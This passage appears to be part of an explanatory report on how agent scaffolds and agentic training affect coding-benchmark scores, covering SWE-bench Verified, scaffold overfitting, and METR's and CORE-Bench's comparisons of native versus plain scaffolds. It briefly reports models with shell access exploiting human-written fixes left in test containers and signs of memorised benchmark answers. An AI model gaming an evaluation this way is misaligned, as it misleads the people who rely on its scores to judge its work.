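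Comparisons by a single tester avoid some of these problems. Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, ran its product with Sonnet 4.5 and then removed everything except a shell and tools to read, write and edit files. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* says the score changed very little. The removed tools, listed in Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, included a syntax checker, a search tool and a file viewer with a 100-line window. SWE-agent had offered all three to GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Verdent had a commercial reason to hope for a larger difference, which makes the result more credible. The company concluded that good tools do not improve scores on this benchmark but might help on real projects.

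Vals AI also ran two later models in their developers' native scaffolds, and both scored lower than in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.5 passed 82.6% of tasks in mini-swe-agent and 76.4% in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 88.6% in mini-swe-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The native runs also cost much less per task, $0.65 compared with $1.36 for GPT-5.5 and $0.67 compared with $1.92 for Opus 4.8. The models may have done less work on each task in the native scaffolds.

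Epoch AI said in its review of the benchmark that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do. This no longer holds across the whole range of models. Vals AI's scores with mini-swe-agent range from 7.8% for Cohere's Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, a much wider spread than any difference in the table. Epoch AI's view is easier to defend for leading models of the same period. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 78.2% and 78.8%, so a better prompt or a little more reasoning for one could change their order.

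### The benchmark in late 2026

By September 2026, the top scores on SWE-bench Verified were close to 100%. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all using mini-swe-agent, and has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". The SWE-bench website now shows the bash-only list by default for Verified results.

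The highest scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that the audit found faulty, unless the maintainers have since repaired some of them. In one of these tasks, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. A model can pass such a task by guessing luckily or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found signs of memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a parameter that a later release of the software had introduced.

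In September 2025, users discovered that the test containers still held each project's later history, including the human-written fix, so models with shell access could find the answers there. Lieret replied that only recent models had begun to exploit this, in a small fraction of tasks, and that new containers removed the relevant history. Scores from before the change may be slightly too high.

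The tasks are also narrow. Software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that 231 of the 500 come from a single project, the web framework Django. Good results with a bare shell on well-known Python libraries are weak evidence of how well it would work with other languages or private code.

Once a benchmark is saturated, it can't measure much difference between scaffolds. If a better scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's odds of solving a task by the same factor as Anthropic's set-up did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score would rise from 97.0% to 98.1%, or about five more tasks. Testers have moved to harder benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, but those are becoming saturated too. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

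## How training can take over the work of a scaffold

Lieret attributed the success of mini-swe-agent to the fact that companies had begun to train models as agents. The largest companies publish few details of this training, but several teams that work with open models have described theirs step by step. Their results show that training can replace parts of a scaffold, but can also leave a model dependent on the scaffold it was trained in.

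### One round of agentic reinforcement learning

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen family to fix bugs, mostly with mini-swe-agent as the practice scaffold. They began with imitation (supervised fine-tuning), in which a model learns to reproduce recorded trajectories. They had collected about 107,000 of these from two stronger models. The coding-model company Poolside also puts imitation first and reinforcement learning last in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce, and imitation makes the model good enough to pass some tasks.

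The tasks also need to be the right difficulty. Peng and colleagues had the imitation-trained model attempt each candidate task eight times, and kept the roughly 2,000 tasks that it passed one to four times.

Each training step uses 16 tasks, and the model makes up to 16 separate attempts at each. On a bug like the `kernS` crash, the model might reproduce the crash, fix the variable and run the example again in one attempt. In another it might edit the wrong function, and in a third it might run out of turns while still searching. The reward for each attempt depends on the hidden tests. In the simplest version, it is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

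The system then selects eight attempts at the task, with three to five successes among them if possible. It gives attempt *i*, with reward *r_i*, the advantage

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the eight rewards. With three successes and five failures, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each success has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure −0.77. Eight successes or eight failures would leave nothing to compare, which is why the choice of tasks matters.

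Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make text the model wrote in successful attempts more likely and text from failed attempts less likely. The next step repeats the process with the updated model, and training runs for at most 150 steps in this case.

Every command in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even a useless one. Over thousands of attempts, though, useless commands appear in failures about as often as in successes, so the updates to them roughly cancel. Useful commands appear more often in successes, so training makes them more likely.

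All of this depends on correct rewards. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team found that about 16% of the early trajectories for its coding model contained a fault in the test environment. Some of these faults reversed the test result, so training rewarded failures and punished successes. After repairs brought the error rate below 2%, training runs collapsed about a tenth as often.

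### Habits that the reward can teach

Much of what SWE-agent supplied in 2024 has a counterpart in this training. The simplest example is making valid tool calls. Attempts with many malformed calls tend to fail because each one wastes a turn, so training on test results alone discourages them. The KwaiKAT team added direct penalties for calls with missing or wrong parameters and for calls the model wrote inside its private reasoning, where the scaffold could not run them.

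SWE-agent kept searches narrow by not listing more than 50 results. KAT-Coder's training instead gives a failed attempt partial credit for finding the right files. The score is lower for both missed files and irrelevant ones, so listing the whole repository is not a good strategy.

Hidden tests teach a model less well to test its own work, because a lucky patch gets the same reward as a careful one. Peng and colleagues therefore added a second reward, for which a language model reads the whole trajectory and scores it on seven criteria. Six of these, with 85% of the weight, concern the agent's own checks, such as whether its tests reproduce the reported bug and whether it responded when a check failed. Mini-swe-agent's prompt recommends similar steps, but a model trained this way may take them without the advice.

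To teach recovery from errors, the KwaiKAT team put missing dependencies, failed commands and cut-off output into its training environments. When the model kept failing a task, the team gave it a hint about what to inspect, which raised the pass rate on such tasks from zero to about 20%. The team then generated a new version of each successful trajectory without the hint and trained the model on it, so the model learned to make these inspections without being told to.

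A model needs no special reward to learn when to stop, because it gets no reward if it never submits a patch and fails more often if it submits before checking its patch.

Peng and colleagues measured the combined effect with the scaffold unchanged. In mini-swe-agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified before their training and 69.7% after reinforcement learning with the second reward. With an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, imitation raised the score to 64.3%, and reinforcement learning added only 3.2 points. Some of the improvement people credit to reinforcement learning may therefore come from the imitation stage before it.

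### Habits that fit only one scaffold

Skill at fixing bugs and skill at using one particular scaffold both raise the pass rate, so the reward strengthens both. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* names three kinds of overfitting that can result:

- Format overfitting: the model gets used to one way of writing actions and produces more unreadable calls when a scaffold expects another.
- Context-structure overfitting: the model relies on the order in which its scaffold arranges the history, and works less well when the order changes.
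- Control-flow overfitting: the model relies on the scaffold to tell it when to reflect or stop, and does not plan for itself without those prompts.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured how much performance models lose when their scaffold changes. It compared the SWE-bench Verified scores of four fine-tuned open models, and of the two Qwen models they were fine-tuned from, in four scaffolds. One of the scaffolds, OpenCode, is an open-source coding agent with a separate planning phase.

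| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | OpenCode (%) | Claude Code (%) | OpenHands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 | 29.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 | 52.6 |
| SERA-32B | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 25.2 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 | 49.7 |

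The Nebius model, trained on OpenHands trajectories, scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, while the model it started from scored only 11 points lower. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, a clear case of format overfitting. OpenCode could not parse its tool calls, and most runs contained no usable action.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the divergence, because each starting model's scores vary by fewer points across scaffolds than those of any fine-tuned model. Comparing points is misleading here, since a model that passes 29% of tasks cannot lose more than 29 points. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B's odds of passing were 4.7 times as high in OpenHands as in mini-swe-agent. After fine-tuning, the ratio was 1.8 for SWE-Lego, 3.3 for SERA and 5.5 for Nex-N1, so two of the three models depended less on the choice between these scaffolds than Qwen3-32B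 did. The Nebius model fits the conclusion better, since its ratio was 3.9, up from 2.1 for its starting model.

All four fine-tuned models also beat their starting models in mini-swe-agent, so part of what they had learned carried over. Some of the drop may be due to differences in settings, since the models' OpenHands scores are published results, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three scaffolds themselves.

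The scaffold a model trains in still seems to matter a lot. Peng and colleagues got their 67.5% with another version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they trained mostly in mini-swe-agent and tested there. That is more than three times the Nebius model's score in the same scaffold, though the two teams' data and methods also differed.

*CoTrace* (2026) developed a model and its scaffold together, then tested three versions of the model on SWE-bench Lite, both in mini-swe-agent and in the scaffold adopted for each version. The starting model passed 34.7% in mini-swe-agent and 37.3% in its own scaffold. The version trained by imitation fell to 24.7% in mini-swe-agent but passed 35.0% in its own scaffold. It ended 155 runs without a patch in mini-swe-agent, compared with 64 in its own scaffold. The version trained with reinforcement learning passed 36.7% in mini-swe-agent and 41.0%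 in its own scaffold. Habits learned by imitation may be more closely tied to a scaffold than those learned through reinforcement learning, but one set of three versions can't establish that.

### Practice in several scaffolds

An obvious remedy is to vary the scaffold during training. The KwaiKAT team trained its model in mini-swe-agent, whose simple trajectories give a clean training signal. It also used Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and other scaffolds that shorten or rearrange the history, and randomly varied tool names, argument formats and prompts. The team's main results all come from Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would do in an unfamiliar scaffold.

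In the *DCAS* comparison, Nex-N1, which had learned from trajectories in several formats, did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code but lost about 24 points in OpenCode and 35 in mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that a broader training mixture is not enough by itself to prevent such drops.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied scaffolds more systematically. They divided a scaffold into five parts (the system prompt, the tools, the format of results, context handling and workflow) and made three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. One version of the tools, for example, has meaningless names and includes decoys that do nothing.

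Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. They tested on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, which they had not used in training. The tasks involved general work with files rather than bug fixing. These are the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on their main benchmark:

| Training | Original scaffold (%) | Unseen combinations (%) | Claude Code (%) |
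|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| One scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one scaffold lost almost 12 points in the unseen combinations, while the model trained in 18 lost only 1 point. Training in 18 scaffolds barely reduced performance in the original one. Bai and colleagues compared trajectories and found the largest improvements in keeping track of progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors.

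The unseen combinations were only partly new, because the model had trained with every version of every part in other arrangements. On Claude Code, a harder test, the advantage of variety was 3.6 points. However, with a smaller model and the same amount of training, using all 243 scaffolds gave lower scores than using the selected 18.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found that training gave almost no benefit on bug fixing. They trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four scaffolds, using two ways of calculating the reinforcement-learning advantage. The average gains in those scaffolds were 0.48 and 0.77 points. In a minimal loop not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The scaffold mattered far more than the training, with average pass rates ranging from 2.1% in Aider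 to 9.3% in OpenHands.

This was a hard setting for any kind of reinforcement learning, because the model failed more than 90% of the test tasks and trained on a fixed set of old attempts instead of making new ones as it improved. Le and colleagues also didn't train a version in a single scaffold, so their results can't show what the mixture contributed. Together, the three studies suggest that variety helps when it covers the ways a new scaffold will differ, and that adding a few more formats may not cover them.

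Thangarajah and colleagues think planning is what's missing, because scaffolds differ in whether and when they prompt the model to plan. Asking two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by about 2 points, a small part of what most of the models lost when they changed scaffold. Plans from stronger models helped much more, but those plans may also include part of the solution. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included explicit plans, and report consistent gains in scaffolds it had not been trained in.

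### Distilling a scaffold into the weights

A developer can also build a good scaffold, train the model to reproduce its effects, and then remove the scaffold. Researchers call this distillation. Training the model to imitate recorded successful runs may not work, because the runs may contain calls to tools the model will no longer have.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, found a way around this. They had one model develop specialised scaffolds for three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps, and working out which chemicals could produce a given compound. Then a small student model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked on the tasks in a minimal loop with only a shell. Before each action took effect, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared it with the guidance in the specialised scaffold. If the action was poor, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it with a better one that needed only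 the shell. For example, if the student tried to finish without checking its work, the replacement could be a command that ran a check. The student trained on the corrected trajectories and then worked alone.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets (%) | Apps (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal loop | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 |
| Untrained, specialised scaffold | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Trained, minimal loop | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 |

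On spreadsheet and app tasks, the trained model did better without the specialised scaffold than the untrained model did with it. Each figure comes from a single run on at most 168 tasks, so the 5-point lead on spreadsheets could be chance. The trained model's gains were larger when both models used the minimal loop, and those are less likely to be chance.

The model also learned specific procedures from training. Ye and colleagues found 60 chemistry tasks on which the untrained model had checked its answer with RDKit, a chemistry library, only when it had the specialised scaffold. After training, it did so on all 60 without the scaffold. But the scaffold also supplied knowledge about reactions, as well as code for generating and checking candidates, and the trained model still scored 8 points below the result achieved with that scaffold. Procedures seem easier to train into a small model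 than specialist knowledge.

Simpler forms of imitation failed on the chemistry tasks. When the student imitated GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the specialised scaffold, its score in the minimal loop fell from 12% to 3%. It kept calling tools that the minimal loop didn't have, often until it ran out of turns. When it imitated its own runs in the specialised scaffold, its score stayed at 12%.

Imitating GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the minimal loop also left the student at 12%, so missing tools are not the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues suggest that a strong model rarely gets into the difficulties a weak one does, so its runs contain few examples of recovering from them. General help from the stronger model was not enough either, since the student scored 11% when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected it without the scaffold's guidance.

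### Has the headroom moved into training?

The direct test is to compare one model's scores in a minimal and an elaborate scaffold, both before and after training. If training has taken over the elaborate scaffold's work, the score in the minimal scaffold should rise, and the elaborate one should then add little.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a scaffold for travel-planning tasks, keeping edits that passed a test. They then trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on the models' own best runs in the improved scaffold. They did the same with the larger model on a set of web tasks. The table shows how many points the richer scaffold added before and after training, on tasks not used in the rewriting or the training. The travel-planning scores measure the quality of a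 plan from 0 to 100. The last two rows are calculated from the *CoTrace* results above.

| Tasks, model and training | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-4B | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Travel planning, Qwen3.5-9B | 11.9 | −0.5 |
| Web tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 8.8 | 10.0 to 11.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite, *CoTrace*, imitation | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| SWE-bench Lite, *CoTrace*, reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 4.3 |

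The 9-billion-parameter model's travel-planning results are consistent with training having taken over the scaffold's work. Training raised its score in the original scaffold from 32.3 to 45.4, slightly above the 44.2 that the untrained model scored in the improved scaffold. The improved scaffold did not raise the trained model's score any further. Tian and colleagues also trained a control version on the same trajectories, but with the model's replies shuffled among them. It scored well below the untrained model, so the gain came from the content of the trajectories and not merely from extra training.

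Training and the better scaffold each helped the smaller model, and using both helped most. The gap between the scaffolds may have narrowed by about 4 points, but a change that small could be measurement noise.

On the web tasks, training did not narrow the gap. Most of that scaffold's benefit during development came from showing the model the two most recent web pages instead of one. Training can't supply a page that the scaffold leaves out, although it can teach a model to check its work.

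The *CoTrace* rows are evidence against the idea that training usually closes the gap, but weaker evidence than they seem. The richer scaffold changed from one version of the model to the next, and on 300 tasks the difference between 2.6 and 4.3 points is only five tasks. Tian and colleagues' original scaffold also wasn't minimal, because it already recorded the task's state and blocked some kinds of mistakes.

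Ye and colleagues also tested a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the minimal loop and in the specialised scaffolds first developed for Qwen3.5-9B. Compared with the minimal loop, the specialised scaffold raised the model's score by 1 point on spreadsheets, lowered it by 1.8 on apps, and raised it by 16 on chemistry. We would expect this pattern if GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned the general procedures but still benefited from specialist tools and knowledge. However, the test included no earlier version of the model for comparison, and a scaffold made for a weaker model may suit a stronger one badly.

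Training can therefore replace what a scaffold contributes, and in one case it replaced all of it. This doesn't show that training is why the scaffold gap shrank for the leading models, because there are at least four other possible reasons.

### Other explanations for the smaller gap

Longer context windows could have made some scaffold features unnecessary. SWE-agent shortened old observations to save space, while mini-swe-agent keeps everything, which works only if the whole run fits in the context window. This is probably a minor factor in bug fixing, because the trajectories that Peng and colleagues collected averaged about 21,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo could already take 128,000 in 2024, although it may have used long inputs less well than newer models do. A tester could check by limiting a new model to an older model's context length. If the gap between elaborate and minimal scaffolds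 stayed small, the longer window would not be the reason it shrank.

Models have also become more capable in general. A model that has read more code and reasons better may write a correct `sed` command without any agentic training. Separating the effect of general capability from that of agentic training would take the same before-and-after comparison. The open-model studies come close, but a company has usually already trained their "untrained" models to follow instructions and perhaps to use tools.

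Minimal scaffolds may also have become familiar to models through training. Almost 90% of Peng and colleagues' imitation data came from mini-swe-agent, and they also used it for reinforcement learning. The KwaiKAT team and PSRL train models in it too. When a tester runs such a model in mini-swe-agent, the model has the help of a familiar scaffold, so a good score may be weak evidence of how well it would do in an unfamiliar one. Testers could check this by running the model in a new minimal loop with an unusual command format and a different layout for results. If it did much worse there than in mini-swe-agent, familiarity would explain part of the small gap between minimal and elaborate scaffolds.

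The last possibility is contamination, which can make scaffolds look equally good because the model has memorised the tasks. If that explains the small gap, the gap should widen again on tasks written after the model's training data ends. Otherwise, it should stay small.

These explanations can all be partly true, and current evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The training studies that compare scaffolds directly mostly used open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, many of which still failed most of their tasks. Larger models might transfer learned behavior between scaffolds more easily, or they might come to depend on their developers' own tools. The developers are best placed to find out, since they have the versions from before and after agentic training and could run both in a familiar scaffold and a new one.

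## Early 2026: Claude Code and Codex tested against plainer scaffolds

Most of the evidence so far comes from short bug fixes. The to-do lists, subagents and long prompts of Claude Code and Codex might matter more on tasks that would take a person several hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses many such tasks, but some readers doubted its results because it runs most models in its own scaffolds. In a note of 13 February 2026, METR compared those scaffolds with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.

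### METR's four set-ups

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of success. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) estimated that 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, though it had timed people on only five of those.

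| Model | METR's scaffold | Native scaffold | Samples with the native scaffold ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

METR's ReAct is a plain loop. Before each action in Triframe, an adviser subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated one.

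Codex is closer to ReAct than Claude Code is. Like ReAct, it runs in a simple loop, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. The prompts in Codex and Claude Code are much longer than those in METR's scaffolds, and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

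METR ran the native scaffolds through existing wrappers for Inspect, its testing software. It added messages telling the agent how many tokens remained, and it retried requests that timed out. It then looked for technical faults in transcripts from tasks where a native scaffold had done much worse than METR's own. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It also checked all the runs for cheating.

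### How much the comparison could detect

The percentages in the table come from bootstrapping. METR repeatedly drew random samples of task families, tasks and runs from the real results, with replacement, and recalculated the horizons for each sample. A scaffold with a clear advantage would be ahead in nearly every sample. Claude Code was ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what chance would give, and Triframe was ahead of Codex in about 85%. METR found neither difference statistically significant.

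A bootstrap share measures how consistently one scaffold leads, but not by how much. If Claude Code's horizon were one minute longer than ReAct's in every sample, its share would be 100%. If the measurements are noisy, the share can also be near 50% even when there is a real difference between the scaffolds. In January, METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The comparison between scaffolds is more precise than this, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both scaffolds alike.

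A rough calculation shows what size of difference METR could have missed. On a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are

odds = (*h*/*t*)^β,

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR had earlier measured a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so (162/30)^β = 4 and β is about 0.82. Doubling the horizon would then multiply the odds by 2^0.82, or 1.77, and raise the chance of success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to 64%.

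On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5's odds of passing were 1.28 times as high in Anthropic's set-up as in mini-swe-agent. The same odds ratio would lengthen a time horizon by about 35%. METR's measurements can change that much without a detectable change in performance. When METR switched from its older testing software to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34% on the same tasks, from 122 to 164 minutes, but METR found no significant difference when it compared the results task by task. METR's result for Claude Code is therefore good evidence against a very large advantage over ReAct, but weak evidence against an advantage as small as the one on SWE-bench Verified.

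METR had reached a similar conclusion in less formal tests of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon below one hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. A simple loop with automatic context compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's scaffold, but METR had spent much less time refining the loop.

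### Possible handicaps for the native scaffolds

Claude Code and Codex may need more tokens than METR's scaffolds. METR gave each model the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It then plotted what each agent would have scored with a smaller budget by counting any run that had not finished within that budget as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran that agent with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary horizon barely changed.

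Using GPT-5 may have put Codex at a disadvantage, because OpenAI also offers GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in that scaffold. METR used GPT-5 to compare Codex more directly with Triframe, and doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than twice the horizon. The effect could still be substantial, since by the calculation above a doubling adds 14 points on tasks near the horizon.

Some failures suggest that the native scaffolds suit a different way of working. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering, for example, to commit its changes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results. METR thinks its wrappers are still rough, and that a prompt discouraging the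 agent from giving up early could improve results moderately.

METR did not find the overall result very surprising, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the work as it proceeds. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* was written without knowledge of METR's tests of the native scaffolds. Its author learned of them in the comments and called the result "really surprising".

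### ReAct against Triframe

Only the Opus 4.5 comparison sets a minimal scaffold against an elaborate one. In the GPT-5 comparison, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, was more elaborate than OpenAI's Codex, which lacks Triframe's advisers and raters. Codex did not beat Triframe on these tasks, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 would have done as well in a minimal scaffold.

In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct. If both findings hold, Triframe's more elaborate scaffold still helped GPT-5 but gave Opus 4.5 no advantage, and may have hurt it. Triframe's advantage with GPT-5 may not come from dividing the work into roles, since Triframe also generates several candidate actions at each step and chooses among them. This is similar to the repeated attempts that raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, except that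 those repeated the whole task.

METR normally chooses a scaffold for each model using a small, separate set of development tasks, so it compared the native scaffolds with the general scaffold that seemed to suit each model better. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but considers it suitable for reasoning models from any company.

A later experiment by Starace had the opposite result about which models benefit. It tested a planner, actor and rater scaffold modelled loosely on Triframe, using GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and work with files. On the harder questions, excluding runs affected by a software fault, this scaffold beat ReAct by 28 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and by less than 2 points with GPT-5.5. But the tools may account for some of the difference, because Starace's ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead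 of a search tool and had no text editor. Neither experiment supports a general rule about which company's models need more structure.

### The reversal on CORE-Bench

Ten weeks before METR's note, the same model running in Claude Code had produced a very different result on CORE-Bench, which measures whether an agent can reproduce the findings of published scientific papers. In the benchmark's hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs the required software, runs the code, and answers questions about the output and figures.

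CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a team led from Princeton built to compare models under the same conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. For CORE-Bench, the team used a scaffold called CORE-Agent, with prompts written specifically for reproducing papers. They also built a "generalist" scaffold for several benchmarks.

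Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran it in Claude Code and got 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reported the result after the HAL team spent three days validating it. Carlini's runs with three other Claude models appear on HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The CORE-Agent column shows each model's better result from two reasoning settings.

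| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.33 | 46.67 | 13.3 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.11 | 42.22 | −8.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.44 | 62.22 | 17.8 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.22 | 77.78 | 35.6 | 4.79 |

The benchmark has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5 went from 19 passes to 35. Each entry is a single run, but a difference of 16 tasks is hard to attribute to chance. Opus 4.1's apparent loss in Claude Code is only four tasks. That loss may mean little, because the model's score in CORE-Agent fell by the same amount, from 51.11% to 42.22%, when the HAL team gave it a larger reasoning budget.

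Claude Code scored higher with Opus 4.5 even though its run cost less, at $87 compared with $169 in CORE-Agent. Both costs are HAL's estimates, which ignore discounts for repeated input.

The 78% score came from the original automatic grading. Carlini had also noticed that the grader rejected some correct answers, either over tiny rounding differences or because the question had more than one valid reading. The HAL team checked eight such tasks by hand and accepted all of Opus 4.5's answers. It also removed a task that no agent could complete because the paper's dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks. Of the 53-point total rise, about 36 points came with the change of scaffold and 18 with the regrading.

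Claude Code's 95.5% is not comparable with CORE-Agent's 42%, because regrading might also have raised CORE-Agent's score. But even with credit for all eight disputed tasks, CORE-Agent would have passed at most 27 of 44, or 61%, still 34 points behind Claude Code.

Kapoor was unsure what had held Opus 4.5 back in CORE-Agent but suggested two explanations. The Claude 4.5 models may be much better tuned to Claude Code than earlier models were, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had worked well for weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The best agents scored only about 20% when the team created the benchmark.

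CORE-Agent's specialised instructions are probably not the whole explanation. If they were, Opus 4.5 should have scored higher with HAL's generalist scaffold, which was not specific to CORE-Bench, than with CORE-Agent. It scored only 33.33% with the generalist scaffold, according to HAL's results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The two HAL scaffolds may share another fault, or Claude Code may have something that both lack.

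The result undermined HAL's assumption that one scaffold could serve many models well enough to compare them. Kapoor wrote that the team was now considering different scaffolds for different models. The result is harder to use as evidence about the gap between elaborate and minimal scaffolds, because CORE-Agent is an older scaffold built for one benchmark, and its low score does not show how Opus 4.5 would have done with only a shell.

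### The DeepSWE pilot

DeepSWE, a programming benchmark from the company Datacurve, provides a further comparison. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 long tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Each task has a hand-written program that checks what the code does without requiring a particular implementation. This avoids some of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

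In a May 2026 pilot on ten tasks, Datacurve found that mini-swe-agent matched or beat native scaffolds. Taken at face value, this extends the 2025 results from short bug fixes to longer work on fresh tasks.

Ten tasks are too few to establish that. If a native scaffold had a true success rate of 60% on such tasks and mini-swe-agent had one of 50%, mini-swe-agent would still match or beat it in about 41% of ten-task pilots, assuming every run is independent.

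Datacurve also suspects that its prompt helped mini-swe-agent. This is plausible because someone writing a prompt for a benchmark knows that the agent will work alone and knows what a finished solution must include. The prompts in Claude Code and Codex have to serve many kinds of work, often with a user present. The pilot's results may therefore reflect the prompts as much as the scaffolds. Adding the same instructions to the native scaffolds would help separate the two effects.

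The full DeepSWE benchmark can't settle how the scaffolds compare, since all its current results use mini-swe-agent. That choice has nevertheless become influential. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its intelligence and coding indices.

### Why Claude Code won on one benchmark and not the other

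The difference between the METR and CORE-Bench results is probably not due to chance. If Claude Code had multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of success on METR's tasks by 4.8, as it did on CORE-Bench, the formula above implies that the model's time horizon would have been more than six times as long, and METR would almost certainly have noticed an increase that large.

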